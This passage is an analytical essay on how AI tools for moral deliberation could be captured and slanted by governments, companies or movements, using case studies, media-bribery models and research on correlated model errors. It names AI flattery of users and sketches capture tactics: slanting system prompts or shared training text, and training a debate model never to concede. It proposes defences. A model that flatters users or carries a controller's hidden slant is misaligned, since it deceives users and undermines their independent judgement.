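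People who own their AI agents may not control the model those agents run on. If a million people own agents that all run on one company's model and install its updates automatically, the company can change every agent at once, however carefully the owners have written their instructions. An owner could refuse the updates, but the agent would become outdated. Ownership therefore protects people best when they can keep a working copy of the model and decide when to replace it.

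A second way is to let a community run one tool together. Members may elect administrators, discuss changes until they agree, or vote. Wikipedia works roughly like this, and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites research finding that Wikipedia articles showed less bias the more often people had revised them. The paper contrasts Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For example, Wikipedia describes neutrally how Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against most abortions in 2019, while Grokipedia's account introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but it has not reviewed any since about April 2026, so a single author now controls what its articles say.

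A few people can control a project even when decisions are put to a vote. Some online projects give people votes in proportion to how many of the project's digital tokens they own. In the four projects that *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined, the three or four largest holders could have decided almost every vote by themselves. Buying enough tokens to overturn most of the results would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which offers some protection. Other projects are easier to take over. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on such projects, describes how an attacker bought 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens and used them to pass a proposal that gave the attacker control.

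If the project is open, members who lose such a fight can still copy it, which programmers call forking, and carry on without the people they distrust. The threat of forking may restrain a controller even if nobody carries it out.

No one has yet reported a takeover of a community-run deliberation tool, but takeovers of an encyclopedia and a blogging network show how shared control fails.

### Croatian Wikipedia

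Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules and chooses its own administrators, who can delete pages and block editors. Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right history. Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered prisoners at Jasenovac, which the Croatian edition called a "collection and labor camp". Editions in English, German and other languages called it a concentration and extermination camp. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, published an assessment that described the episode as "project capture". According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the assessment concluded that the group seemed to consist of real-life friends, ideological sympathizers and political allies.

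In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) asked why this happened to the Croatian edition but not the Serbian one, which was similar in age, language and appeal to nationalists. They conducted 15 interviews with editors and others who knew the projects.

The Croatian edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a new group took over. For a time, one of its leaders was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint and dismiss administrators. Another leader appointed friends as administrators and gave two of them access to the technical records used to identify people who run several accounts. One of the two later fabricated records to protect himself. The group settled its positions in private chats and presented them to everyone else as agreed. It also used fake accounts to rig elections.

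No written rule limited what administrators could do or set a procedure for removing them. So when an editor complained about far-right bias, an administrator could block that editor for hate speech. Administrators repeatedly deleted edits on gay and transgender subjects, citing problems with language or style.

On Serbian Wikipedia, one founder initially made anyone who had edited for a month an administrator and anyone who had stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This produced a leadership split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, who watched one another. The site also had written rules for dismissing an administrator, and only established accounts could vote on a dismissal. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, brought in newcomers and outside attention.

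Kharazian and colleagues conclude that a project is most vulnerable when it is worth capturing, its leadership is closed to newcomers, and it runs on personal relationships rather than rules. Their evidence comes from two cases and people's memories of them. Serbian also has about 7.3 million native speakers to Croatian's 4.9 million, so the Serbian Wikipedia could draw on more editors regardless of how it was governed. But editors have reported similar abuses in other editions, including the Azerbaijani one, where a few people made the important decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups.

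Openness did expose the takeover. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, and *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reports that editors were complaining by about 2007 and that the press had taken up the story by 2010. But exposure changed very little for ten years. The administrators could block local critics, and the process for complaining to Wikipedia's worldwide community failed to resolve the matter. A Foundation official admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

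The right to leave did not help much either. Some disaffected editors moved to the older Serbo-Croatian edition, which most Croatians can read, but readers did not follow them. One editor called that edition "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because search engines put the national edition first.

The group lost power when volunteers finally persuaded the wider Wikipedia community to act. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, and that November the community banned their leader from every edition. The group had exploited the edition's independence, and removing them required an authority above the edition. A community-run deliberation tool would probably need something similar, such as an outside body that can dismiss its administrators but cannot write its prompts.

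### Steem

Steem was a social network that rewarded people for their posts with a digital currency. It ran on a blockchain, a record that many computers store and update together, so no company could alter it alone. Holders of the currency elected 20 "witnesses" to run the main computers and approve software changes, with votes weighted by how much currency each voter held.

In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that had started the network. The company owned a large share of the currency, 30% according to *SoK* and about 20% according to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's essay *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy*. Members had understood that the company would use this share to attract newcomers and build the community. Nothing in the software stopped Sun from voting with it, so on February 24 the witnesses changed the software to disable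 those votes.

Sun's side responded a week later, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported. On March 2, three large exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, committed more than 42 million units of their customers' Steem currency to the voting. Sun's side used these votes to replace all 20 leading witnesses and restore its own votes. The customers had deposited the currency for trading and had not agreed to its use in the vote. Buterin called it a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges give people convenience and take their votes.

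People noticed almost immediately because the blockchain records votes in public. Binance's chief executive said he had thought he was approving a routine upgrade and that Binance had taken no money. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied bribery and withdrew their votes the next day. It also reports that some Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

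Sun still won control of Steem. His opponents then copied the network under the name Hive, leaving out the company's holdings, and moved there. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020) describes the plan, which his opponents announced about two weeks after the takeover.

It is hard to say which side was guilty of capture. Sun's side used other people's votes, but the witnesses had first disabled votes that Sun had paid for, a move Steemit's team called criminal. The system looked decentralized, but because each unit of currency carried one vote, a few institutions could decide everything by acting together. An organizer who lets the public vote on a deliberation tool's prompt should therefore ask who could collect the most votes in a week, and perhaps delay every change long enough for people to object.

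### When leaving works

Leaving worked better for Steem's members than for Croatian Wikipedia's critics. A copy of a blockchain includes everyone's balance, so members lost little by moving, and many of the developers went with them. In his essay, Buterin attributes the rest to legitimacy, meaning that enough people accept an arrangement and expect others to accept it too. Ethereum's rival Ethereum Classic is nearly identical but cannot attract comparable resources, because the community around software is harder to copy than the software itself.

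After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many users tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) tracked 136,009 people who moved and found that their own choices pushed this decentralized network back towards centralization. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) concludes that the migration remained incomplete mainly because people could not take their contacts and reputations with them and found the new system difficult. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites research in which only 2.26% of Twitter users deleted their accounts because of the purchase.

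Someone who reflects alone can change tools more easily than a group can, provided they can export their notes, because they have no followers to lose and don't need others to move with them. If a council runs a consultation on a captured tool, for example, residents could set up an uncaptured copy, but the council would still read the results from the original.

### Communities that insulate their members

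Decentralization keeps a national government or a large company from steering everyone, but it can also give a local leader, such as a pastor, a parent or the head of a commune, complete control over a much smaller group. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers what might happen to families like today's Christian homeschoolers if they could use AI however they wished. Parents can already isolate their children to some extent, and capable AI could let them do it far more thoroughly and for much longer.

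In a short piece of speculative fiction by Ozzie Gooen, who writes about AI and forecasting, each political camp has its own reasoning assistant by 2028. The most accurate assistant is slow, expensive and unpopular, and users of a rival assistant have learned from it to distrust the accurate one. The assistants then compete for uncommitted people, who are the easiest to persuade, until nearly everyone depends on one assistant and won't switch. The story isn't a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls it "trust lock-in", where people trust a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool keeps recommending itself. Forethought recommends open tools with records that anyone can audit, so that people can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust.

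Audits would help people who are willing to read them, but a community that distrusts outsiders will also distrust outside auditors. Open weights may make this problem worse, because a company that offers a closed model can refuse to let anyone use it to dismiss all contrary evidence. Some readers of Shlegeris's argument expected published value documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to prevent such use by requiring the models to be objective, but a leader who runs an altered open model doesn't need the company's permission.

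A serious reply is that communities may choose their own moral guidance. People have long joined monasteries, sent their children to religious schools and avoided books they thought corrupting. If a government or an AI company decided how much doubt every user must face, it would have more power over moral opinion than any pastor has ever had. Shlegeris finds such a policy illiberal and does not think AI companies are obviously the right people to decide how their users should reflect. He adds that the policy might require banning AI systems that conform to their users' beliefs, since many people would want to buy them.

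The reply is convincing when the users are adults who know what they have chosen. Suppose the monks of an abbey vote to use a tool that will not argue against their vows, and anyone in the abbey can read its instructions. They have accepted the steering, so this is not capture. But if the abbot secretly adds an instruction to discourage questions about the abbey's money, he has captured the tool, even though it serves only 30 people. Members are much safer if they can read the instructions and consult another source without being punished.

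Asking whether someone would object to the steering if it had not already changed her makes little sense for a girl who has talked to her parents' chosen tool since she was three, because she has no earlier opinions to appeal to. The same is true of any upbringing, so this cannot be an objection to AI alone. But an ordinary upbringing leaves gaps in the parents' influence, such as when a teacher gives an unconvincing answer, a cousin with different views visits, or the library has a book the parents would not have chosen. A tool that answers every question well, however often she asks, could close most of those gaps.

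A rule could let parents teach what they like, as long as an older child can speak privately to somebody outside the community. This would restrict families far less than an approved list of AI systems. But it would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector could not easily tell what answer a child gets from a model on the family's own computer when asking whether anyone outside can be trusted.

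## Whether a choice of tools prevents capture

People do not have to trust any one tool if they can consult several. A health ministry that has captured one tool for thinking about assisted dying gains less if citizens also use eleven others, run by people who do not want to help it. Plurality means having a choice of several tools whose controllers and sources are independent. It could protect users even if nobody read a system prompt, because anyone who wanted to steer the whole public would have to win over every controller.

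### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when this protection holds for newspapers and television. In the model, a government has done something voters would punish. Every outlet has the evidence, and the government can offer each one money or favours to suppress it.

Suppose a country has eight outlets, and the story would attract an audience worth 10, shared equally among the outlets that report it. An outlet that expects the other seven to keep quiet could break the story alone and earn the full 10, compared with 1.25 if all eight ran it. The government therefore has to offer 10 to each outlet, or 80 in total, to suppress a story worth only 10 to the whole industry.

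In general, buying every outlet pays if

n × τ × a ≤ r

where n is the number of outlets, a is what an outlet would earn as the only one to speak, and r is what the government gains from silence. The factor τ is what it costs the government to give an outlet a benefit worth 1.

Suppose τ is 1, a is 10 and r is 100, so each outlet costs 10 to buy and buying them all is worth 100 to the government. If there are eight outlets, the government buys them all for 80. If there are twelve, buying them all would cost 120, so it buys none, because in this model a single honest outlet informs every voter and buying only eleven would achieve nothing. If there are exactly ten, the government neither gains nor loses by buying them all.

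How easily the government can pay outlets matters as much as how many there are. If it can award a contract worth 10 to a firm at a cost of only 5, then τ is 0.5 and silencing twelve outlets with such contracts costs 60. Besley and Prat expect outlets to be easier to influence when their owners have other businesses that the government can help. That is a bad sign for AI, since many companies that could offer deliberation tools also want public contracts and favorable regulation.

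Besley and Prat's data from 88 countries fit the model loosely. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude. A long-serving leader may also be the reason a country has few newspapers.

### Television in Peru

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He kept contracts and receipts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes. Securing a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000 a month, and the judges cost perhaps $250,000. The television channels cost more than $3 million. Channel 4, the most watched, received $1.5 million a month.

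McMillan and Zoido explain the difference partly by bargaining power. Montesinos needed only some of the opposition politicians, so he could replace any one who asked for too much. But he needed all the popular channels, because even one hostile channel could do great damage, and this let each owner hold out for a high price.

Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to accept a bribe. In September 2000, opposition politicians obtained a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets. The bribed channels then began to show it too, and the government collapsed.

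The bribes fit Besley and Prat's model better than the rest of the story does. Montesinos bought most outlets, rather than all or none, and Fujimori stayed in office while Channel N and several newspapers went on criticizing the government. Small outlets did not inform everyone, and Montesinos could deny what newspapers wrote and make accusations against his critics. The tape was much harder to deny, and it came after a weak economy and a rigged election had already turned many Peruvians against Fujimori. Ukraine's president stayed in office after incriminating tapes were released that same year.

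A government may also be able to take control without paying bribes. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had refused a bribe of $19 million. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which meant that he could no longer own a channel, and a judge gave control to shareholders who were more willing to cooperate. This caused protests in Lima and condemnation abroad. Still, having many competing providers protects people much less when the state can expropriate those providers or order them all to change their tools.

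### What one honest tool can do

Suppose a ministry pays eleven of twelve deliberation tools to leave out the argument that relatives may put pressure on the dying. Users of the twelfth tool still see the argument, but users of the other eleven probably don't hear of it, because friends and newspapers wouldn't treat its omission as news. If the tools are equally popular, the ministry keeps the argument from about eleven-twelfths of users.

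This undermines the reason for the high price. If speaking attracts no new users, a controller cannot demand payment equal to what it would have gained by being the only one to speak. A company might even accept very little to stay silent, since few of its users would notice the omission and leave.

An honest tool has a stronger effect if its maker can show that the makers of the other tools took money. A leaked contract or system prompt would be the closest thing to Montesinos's tape. Rival companies have good reason to look for such evidence, since publishing it could win them the other tools' users, but only some are able to find it. In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, Besley and Prat find that the government pays only the outlets able to uncover the story. By the same logic, a hundred small chatbots whose makers lack the staff to investigate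 would not increase what the ministry has to pay.

### Twelve tools on two base models

Twelve tools can also depend on only a few base models. If seven run on one company's model and five on another's, someone who gets a slant into both models reaches the users of all twelve. At 10 per company, the buyer pays 20 instead of 120. The two developers have more to lose than a small toolmaker and would probably want more than 10, but a buyer who stands to gain 100 could offer each of them almost 50. If toolmakers knew that something was wrong, they could switch to an open-weights model that neither developer controls.

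Choosing tools with different base models does not guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write and test software, warns that different company names are weak evidence of independence. The companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test their models in the same ways.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

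Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

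n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So agreement among the three is worth little more than one judge's opinion. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models. Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weights models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel was not always more accurate. On the main test, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

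Taking a vote among models can even give worse answers than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote failed to select a right answer that some model had given. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that leading models all fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs of them would predict, even when the group includes only one model from each company.

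*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the human forecasters on the same website, but the study was too small to rule it out.

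### Whether models agree about morality

Most of these tests had right answers, and moral questions may be different. Evidence from other open-ended tasks is mixed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored different models' answers as 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this measure makes any two answers to the same request look alike, and that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still counted as similar under the original study's main threshold. But some convergence remained after they allowed for this, and in their own test 80.5% of the models' metaphors compared time to a river. *The One-Word Census* (2026),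 which did compare models with people, also found that one-word answers from 105 models converged.

Models disagree on moral dilemmas more than their shared errors might suggest. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models the 1,000 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum that had most divided its users. Any two of the models gave the same first verdict in only 53% to 66% of cases. GPT-4.1 cleared the person asking in about four-fifths of cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about half.

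The models' reasons vary less than their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) sorted the values that people and models appealed to when judging similar dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, four times its share among people. Pooling answers from several models brought their verdicts slightly closer to people's. The share of answers that found an act acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 22 percentage points for the pool and 25 for the best single models.

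*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models give more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than Americans do. Each company's larger models were further from the American average than its smaller ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' values become more alike as the models grow, whichever company makes them. These values may not be very stable, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the setting they are used in.

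Someone who consults three leading chatbots about a parent's care may therefore get three different verdicts, but all three will probably talk about autonomy and well-being, and perhaps none will mention what a son owes his father. This bias is unintended, but it helps anyone trying to capture users' moral deliberation. They could reach all three models by planting a slant in text that every company collects, and users who see the chatbots agree are likely to take the agreement as confirmation.

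Similarity between tools also makes capture harder in one respect. If a ministry slants the system prompt of one tool while ten others keep giving much the same answers, the slanted one will stand out more than it would among ten tools that all disagreed. The evidence on shared errors is therefore a weak guide to how well users could detect a slant added to a single tool. Comparing tools is a good defence against that kind of capture, though it does little against a slant in the sources they share.

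### Five advisers and a vote

Suppose a user puts a yes-or-no question to five advisers and follows the majority. Each adviser is misleading 30% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least three mislead the user is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If all five repeat one source, they mislead together, and the chance of that is 30%, the same as for one adviser. The table adds an intermediate case and two cases of capture, in which a captured adviser always misleads on this question.

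| The five advisers | Majority misleads | One adviser picked at random misleads |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16% | 30% |
| Share a source on 56% of questions, otherwise independent | 24% | 30% |
| Always share a source | 30% | 30% |
| One captured, four independent | 35% | 44% |
| Two captured, three independent | 66% | 58% |

In the second row, the advisers have the same correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, and more than half of the benefit of asking five disappears. Capture has a larger effect. One captured adviser more than doubles the majority's failure rate, and with two captured, the user would do better to pick an adviser at random. A captor does not need a majority of the advisers, because honest ones sometimes make the same mistake by accident.

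A user could instead treat any disagreement as a reason to look further. The five independent advisers would all mislead the user on only about one question in 400, so at least one would nearly always dissent, as one did in Peru. But the five would also disagree on 83% of all questions, and each time the user would have to judge which side had the better case.

### Whether users want accuracy

Competition between tools helps most if users reward the tool that tells them more. Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their analysis of the prosecutor's choice of evidence to several competing persuaders, and found that more competition tends to increase what the audience learns.

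The meat-substitute company's tool shows why. It got a user to act on 60 moral claims, only 30 of which would have survived a full hearing. Suppose a beef producer offers a rival tool and wants the user to act on as few claims as possible. The producer can start by proving one of the 30 sound claims beyond doubt. That leaves 59 claims, of which 29 are sound, so the user's confidence in each drops to about 49% and the user acts only on the proven one. The meat-substitute company can respond by exposing one unsound claim, which raises confidence in the other 58 to exactly 50%, so the user acts on all of them again. One side or the other can always gain by revealing a little more, until the user knows exactly which 30 claims are sound.

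The result depends on the rivals wanting different things and on the user seeing what both reveal. Two makers of meat substitutes would both be happy with the original 60 claims, and neither would add anything. AI companies compete for users, but none of them wants to pay for the harm its products do, so asking five of their chatbots about liability law may be little better than asking one.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. If readers mostly agree with one another, every newspaper slants its stories the same way, and competition only lowers prices. If readers are divided, each newspaper slants its stories toward its own side. Someone who read all of them could piece together a balanced account, but few people would want to. Besley and Prat acknowledge that in such a market, more outlets can mean more bias.

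Moral questions seem to fall under both accounts. A woman deciding whether to move her mother into a care home has to live with the result and may have no settled view. She has good reason to want the strongest objections, so the first account fits her fairly well. A man who has campaigned against abortion for 20 years and asks a chatbot about it is more likely to want help winning an argument.

The second account probably deserves more weight for moral questions in general than for news. Events expose bad moral advice less often than they expose bad reporting. Training on users' ratings has already led ChatGPT to flatter them. A chatbot can also agree with each user in private, whereas a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, so even a tool with no competitors could divide its users as Mullainathan and Shleifer describe.

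Capture is also cheaper when users prefer tools that agree with them. In the example with twelve outlets, an honest outlet could earn 10 by being the only one to speak out. If only a tenth of users would switch to a tool because it told them something unwelcome, that reward falls to 1, and the government could silence all twelve for 12. The government could also have a captured tool agree with each user about everything except assisted dying, so that users already trusted it when the subject came up.

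But strong convictions can also make capture harder. Besley and Prat mention an earlier version of their model in which ideologically divided media are more expensive to silence, as long as voters are flexible about which outlets they use. The makers of a Catholic tool would be unlikely to sell their silence to a ministry that favours assisted dying, whatever the tool's users wanted to hear. The tool would help other citizens only if some of them consulted it.

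### Tools that argue in front of the user

Few people seek out opposing arguments, but a tool could present them by having two AI advisers argue opposite positions on the same screen and letting the user decide. If the ministry's adviser left out the pressure that relatives may put on the dying, its opponent could immediately point out the omission to the same users. This is much closer to the conditions in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model than a market in which each person picks a favourite chatbot.

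Whoever builds the opposing adviser has to want it to win. If the ministry ran both advisers, it could make the one arguing against assisted dying polite, dull and too ready to concede. A disability rights group or a hospice charity would have a reason to build a better one. The two sides would also need equal space and models of similar strength. AI persuaders do better when they can make more factual claims, and the ministry could probably afford the better model.

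Letting the advisers settle the matter between themselves would be risky. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of models discuss the Reddit dilemmas for up to four rounds, most pairs that disagreed at first eventually reached the same verdict, but often because one model made nearly all the changes. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 6 of 1,000 cases and Gemini in 412. When the models answered in turn instead of simultaneously, both tended to follow the verdicts already given, so the speaking order affected the result.

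A controller could exploit either effect, by training its model never to give way or by arranging for it to answer first. The user would then see two advisers agreeing and think the question settled. It would be safer to show the user both cases in full, in random order, and leave the disagreement unresolved.

This experiment had no human audience, so it does not show how people would respond to two opposing advisers. They might weigh the arguments, or they might side with whichever adviser shared their view and become more certain of it. Two advisers also leave out any third position. In a debate between a meat-substitute company and a beef producer, neither side has a reason to mention that lentils are cheaper than both their products.

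### What plurality costs

Consulting several tools takes time, and people who are struggling with a decision may find the disagreement hard to bear. Some will give up and do what they were going to do anyway. Others may conclude that every moral view is as good as any other, although disagreement among chatbots doesn't show that. A controller who could not win people over might settle for confusing them, if the ministry's policy would go ahead unless the public agreed to stop it.

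If each church, party and company has its own tool, members of different groups may also lose the habit of answering one another. As with decentralization, it might be quite easy to capture the members of one party, even though it would be difficult to capture the whole country.

Groups face a further problem because they have to reach one decision. If residents prepare for a consultation on social care with twelve different tools, they may arrive without agreed figures or even a shared understanding of the question. A single official tool would give them a common basis, but it would also give its controller influence over all of them.

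Councils could avoid part of this dilemma by using rival tools within a shared procedure. Residents would first agree on the question and the basic facts. Three tools whose backers want different outcomes would then each draft a group statement, and the residents would rank the drafts, much as participants ranked statements from the Habermas Machine. Someone who had captured two of the tools would still have to beat the third tool's draft. Because every resident would read all three drafts, one honest draft would inform everyone, as one honest outlet does in Besley and Prat's model. The council would still choose the three tools, so residents would need some say in that choice.

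## Whether improving reflection is still good on every moral view

People with very different moral views could all want better reflection if they knew it would be honest. But nobody who adopts a deliberation tool can be certain of that, so whether improving reflection is good on every moral view also depends on how likely capture is and what people would lose by it.

### The break-even chance of capture

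Let p be the chance that somebody captures a tool, B the value of honest reflection with it, and L the loss from captured reflection. B and L both compare the result with a world in which the tool does not exist. The tool is worth having if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of capture. Two people might both value honest reflection at 10 but disagree about the loss from capture. One expects society to correct its moral mistakes in time and puts the loss at 10. The other fears a permanent mistake and puts it at 90.

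| | B | L | Break-even chance | Value of a tool with a 30% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects society to correct mistakes | 10 | 10 | 50% | 4 |
| Fears permanent error | 10 | 90 | 10% | −20 |

The numbers are only illustrations, since the value of moral reflection has no unit. But the break-even chance depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the two people do not have to measure value in the same way.

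A tool is robustly safe only if it is worth having on every moral view under consideration, so its chance of capture must be low enough for the strictest view. If only these two views count, that means below 10%. No tool could satisfy everyone. A zealot who thinks all questioning of the creed is dangerous sees no value in honest reflection, so B is zero or less and even a tool that nobody could capture would fail. The claim of robust safety makes more sense if it covers only people who think they might be wrong about something important.

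Some of those people have good reasons to put L far above B. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters much more than creating happiness may believe that a wrong turn could do far more harm than a right one could do good. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats* offers another reason. It considers a civilization that reflects on its values before spreading to the stars, and warns of "traps", value systems so contagious that merely considering them is likely to lock people in permanently. The civilization has to explore widely enough for most people to come across a good value system while avoiding the traps. According to the essay, there is a substantial chance that a badly run reflection ends in catastrophe, even without a controller who deliberately leads people into a trap.

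L also depends on whether people can undo the damage. The second person's loss of 90 assumes that the mistake is permanent. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance people will discover and reverse the mistake within a few years, and that the loss is then only 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22, and the break-even chance of capture rises from 10% to 31%. A tool with a 30% chance of capture, far too risky before, is now just worth having. For people who fear permanent error, making capture easier to reverse can therefore help as much as making it rarer.

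The formula is too simple because it treats capture as all or nothing. A chain of care homes might slant its tool's answers about the care of ageing parents but not its other answers. Users could still be better off with the tool than without it, although the other answers would also build the trust that makes the slanted ones effective.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p for any real tool. To be about 95% confident that p is below 10%, investigators would have to examine 29 comparable tools and find no capture, because 0.9²⁹ is about 5%. Finding none in five tools would be enough for the same confidence that p is below 50%. Each examination would also have to be thorough enough to detect careful steering.

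### Capture by one's own side

On some moral views, whether capture is a loss depends on who the controller is. If an animal charity secretly slants an AI tool for moral deliberation toward its own view, someone who shares that view and judges only outcomes may welcome it. Someone who shares the view but thinks people should reach their moral conclusions freely will still object.

In *How long is the long reflection?*, published in November 2026, Stefan Torges of Forethought explains why reaching a conclusion oneself might matter. Torges distinguishes learning (coming to more accurate beliefs) from "becoming" (changing what one values). AI can speed up learning enormously, and people can reasonably defer to it about facts, as they already do to experts. But nobody can do the becoming for someone else. An AI system might tell a man that he would give up his wish for revenge if he became a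 more whole person, but he would still want revenge after hearing this. To lose the wish, he would have to live through the change himself, and he may choose not to.

Torges argues that people who let AI settle their values are letting later selves, whom they may find alien, shape the future. If the tool is captured, its controller shapes the future instead, without asking the user. Torges allows an exception to the argument: if there are moral facts, and grasping them is enough to make anyone act on them, then reflection consists only of learning those facts and doesn't also require becoming someone different.

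The disagreement is sharpest when honest reflection could lead the same person to different conclusions. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values "under-defined" if they would confidently adopt very different values each time they went through the process of reflection. Suppose a woman could honestly come to support or oppose assisted dying, and a health ministry secretly steers her toward supporting it. She might have reached the same conclusion anyway and would have stood by it. Someone who looks only at her conclusion will struggle to say what she lost, but someone who values reaching conclusions freely can say that the ministry made a choice that was hers to make.

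If people welcome capture by their own side, each side has a reason to seek control. Suppose two movements disagree about animals, and each values an honest tool at 10, a tool it has captured at 20, and a tool its opponent has captured at −20. If both try to capture the tool, each succeeds half the time and the struggle lowers each side's result by 2, so each averages −2. The first number in each cell is the first movement's result.

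| | Second movement leaves the tool alone | Second movement tries to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| First movement leaves the tool alone | 10, 10 | −20, 20 |
| First movement tries to capture it | 20, −20 | −2, −2 |

Each movement gets a better result by trying to capture the tool, whatever the other does. Both therefore try and end up with −2, although both would have preferred the honest tool. Fear of the other side's success is reason enough to try, even if neither movement is hungry for power.

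The result changes when movements doubt their own views. A movement that is only 70% sure of its view should value capturing the tool at 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 10 it gets from honest reflection. With these numbers, any movement less than 75% sure would rather leave the tool alone if its opponent does too. If it expects its opponent to attempt capture, it will still do the same, because competing gives it −2 and holding back gives it −8. Movements with enough doubt could therefore keep a truce if each could see what the other was doing, but this would not work for movements that are certain of their views.

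It may be best to agree on such a truce early. Lukas Finnveden (2024) points out in *Project ideas* that on many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. People who believe their own views should expect a good method to support those views, so they may all agree now to give it some weight. Once its results go against someone's view, that person has a reason to call it unreliable.

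### Three replies to the fear of capture

Manipulation is much older than AI. Forethought's examples of powerful actors who distorted what people believed include Nazi Germany, the tobacco and sugar lobbies, and the CIA, which ran operations to spread doubt and confusion. There has never been a world in which everyone thinks freely, though critics of deliberation tools sometimes seem to compare the tools with one. Someone who would otherwise have taken his opinion on assisted dying from a slanted newspaper might be only slightly worse off with a captured tool, and an honest one might help him a lot.

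That is a good reason to estimate B and L relative to current conditions, but it doesn't show that L is small. A newspaper cannot answer each reader's objections, and the slants of many rival newspapers partly cancel out, so one captured tool that replaced them all could do more damage than any of them did.

The second reply is that people who reason better are more likely to notice manipulation, so as the tools improve, p should fall or capture should end sooner. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes several tools that could help, including ones that would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, trace a claim back to its source, and show how reliable a speaker has been on a topic. If many people used them, honesty might become more rewarding than deception.

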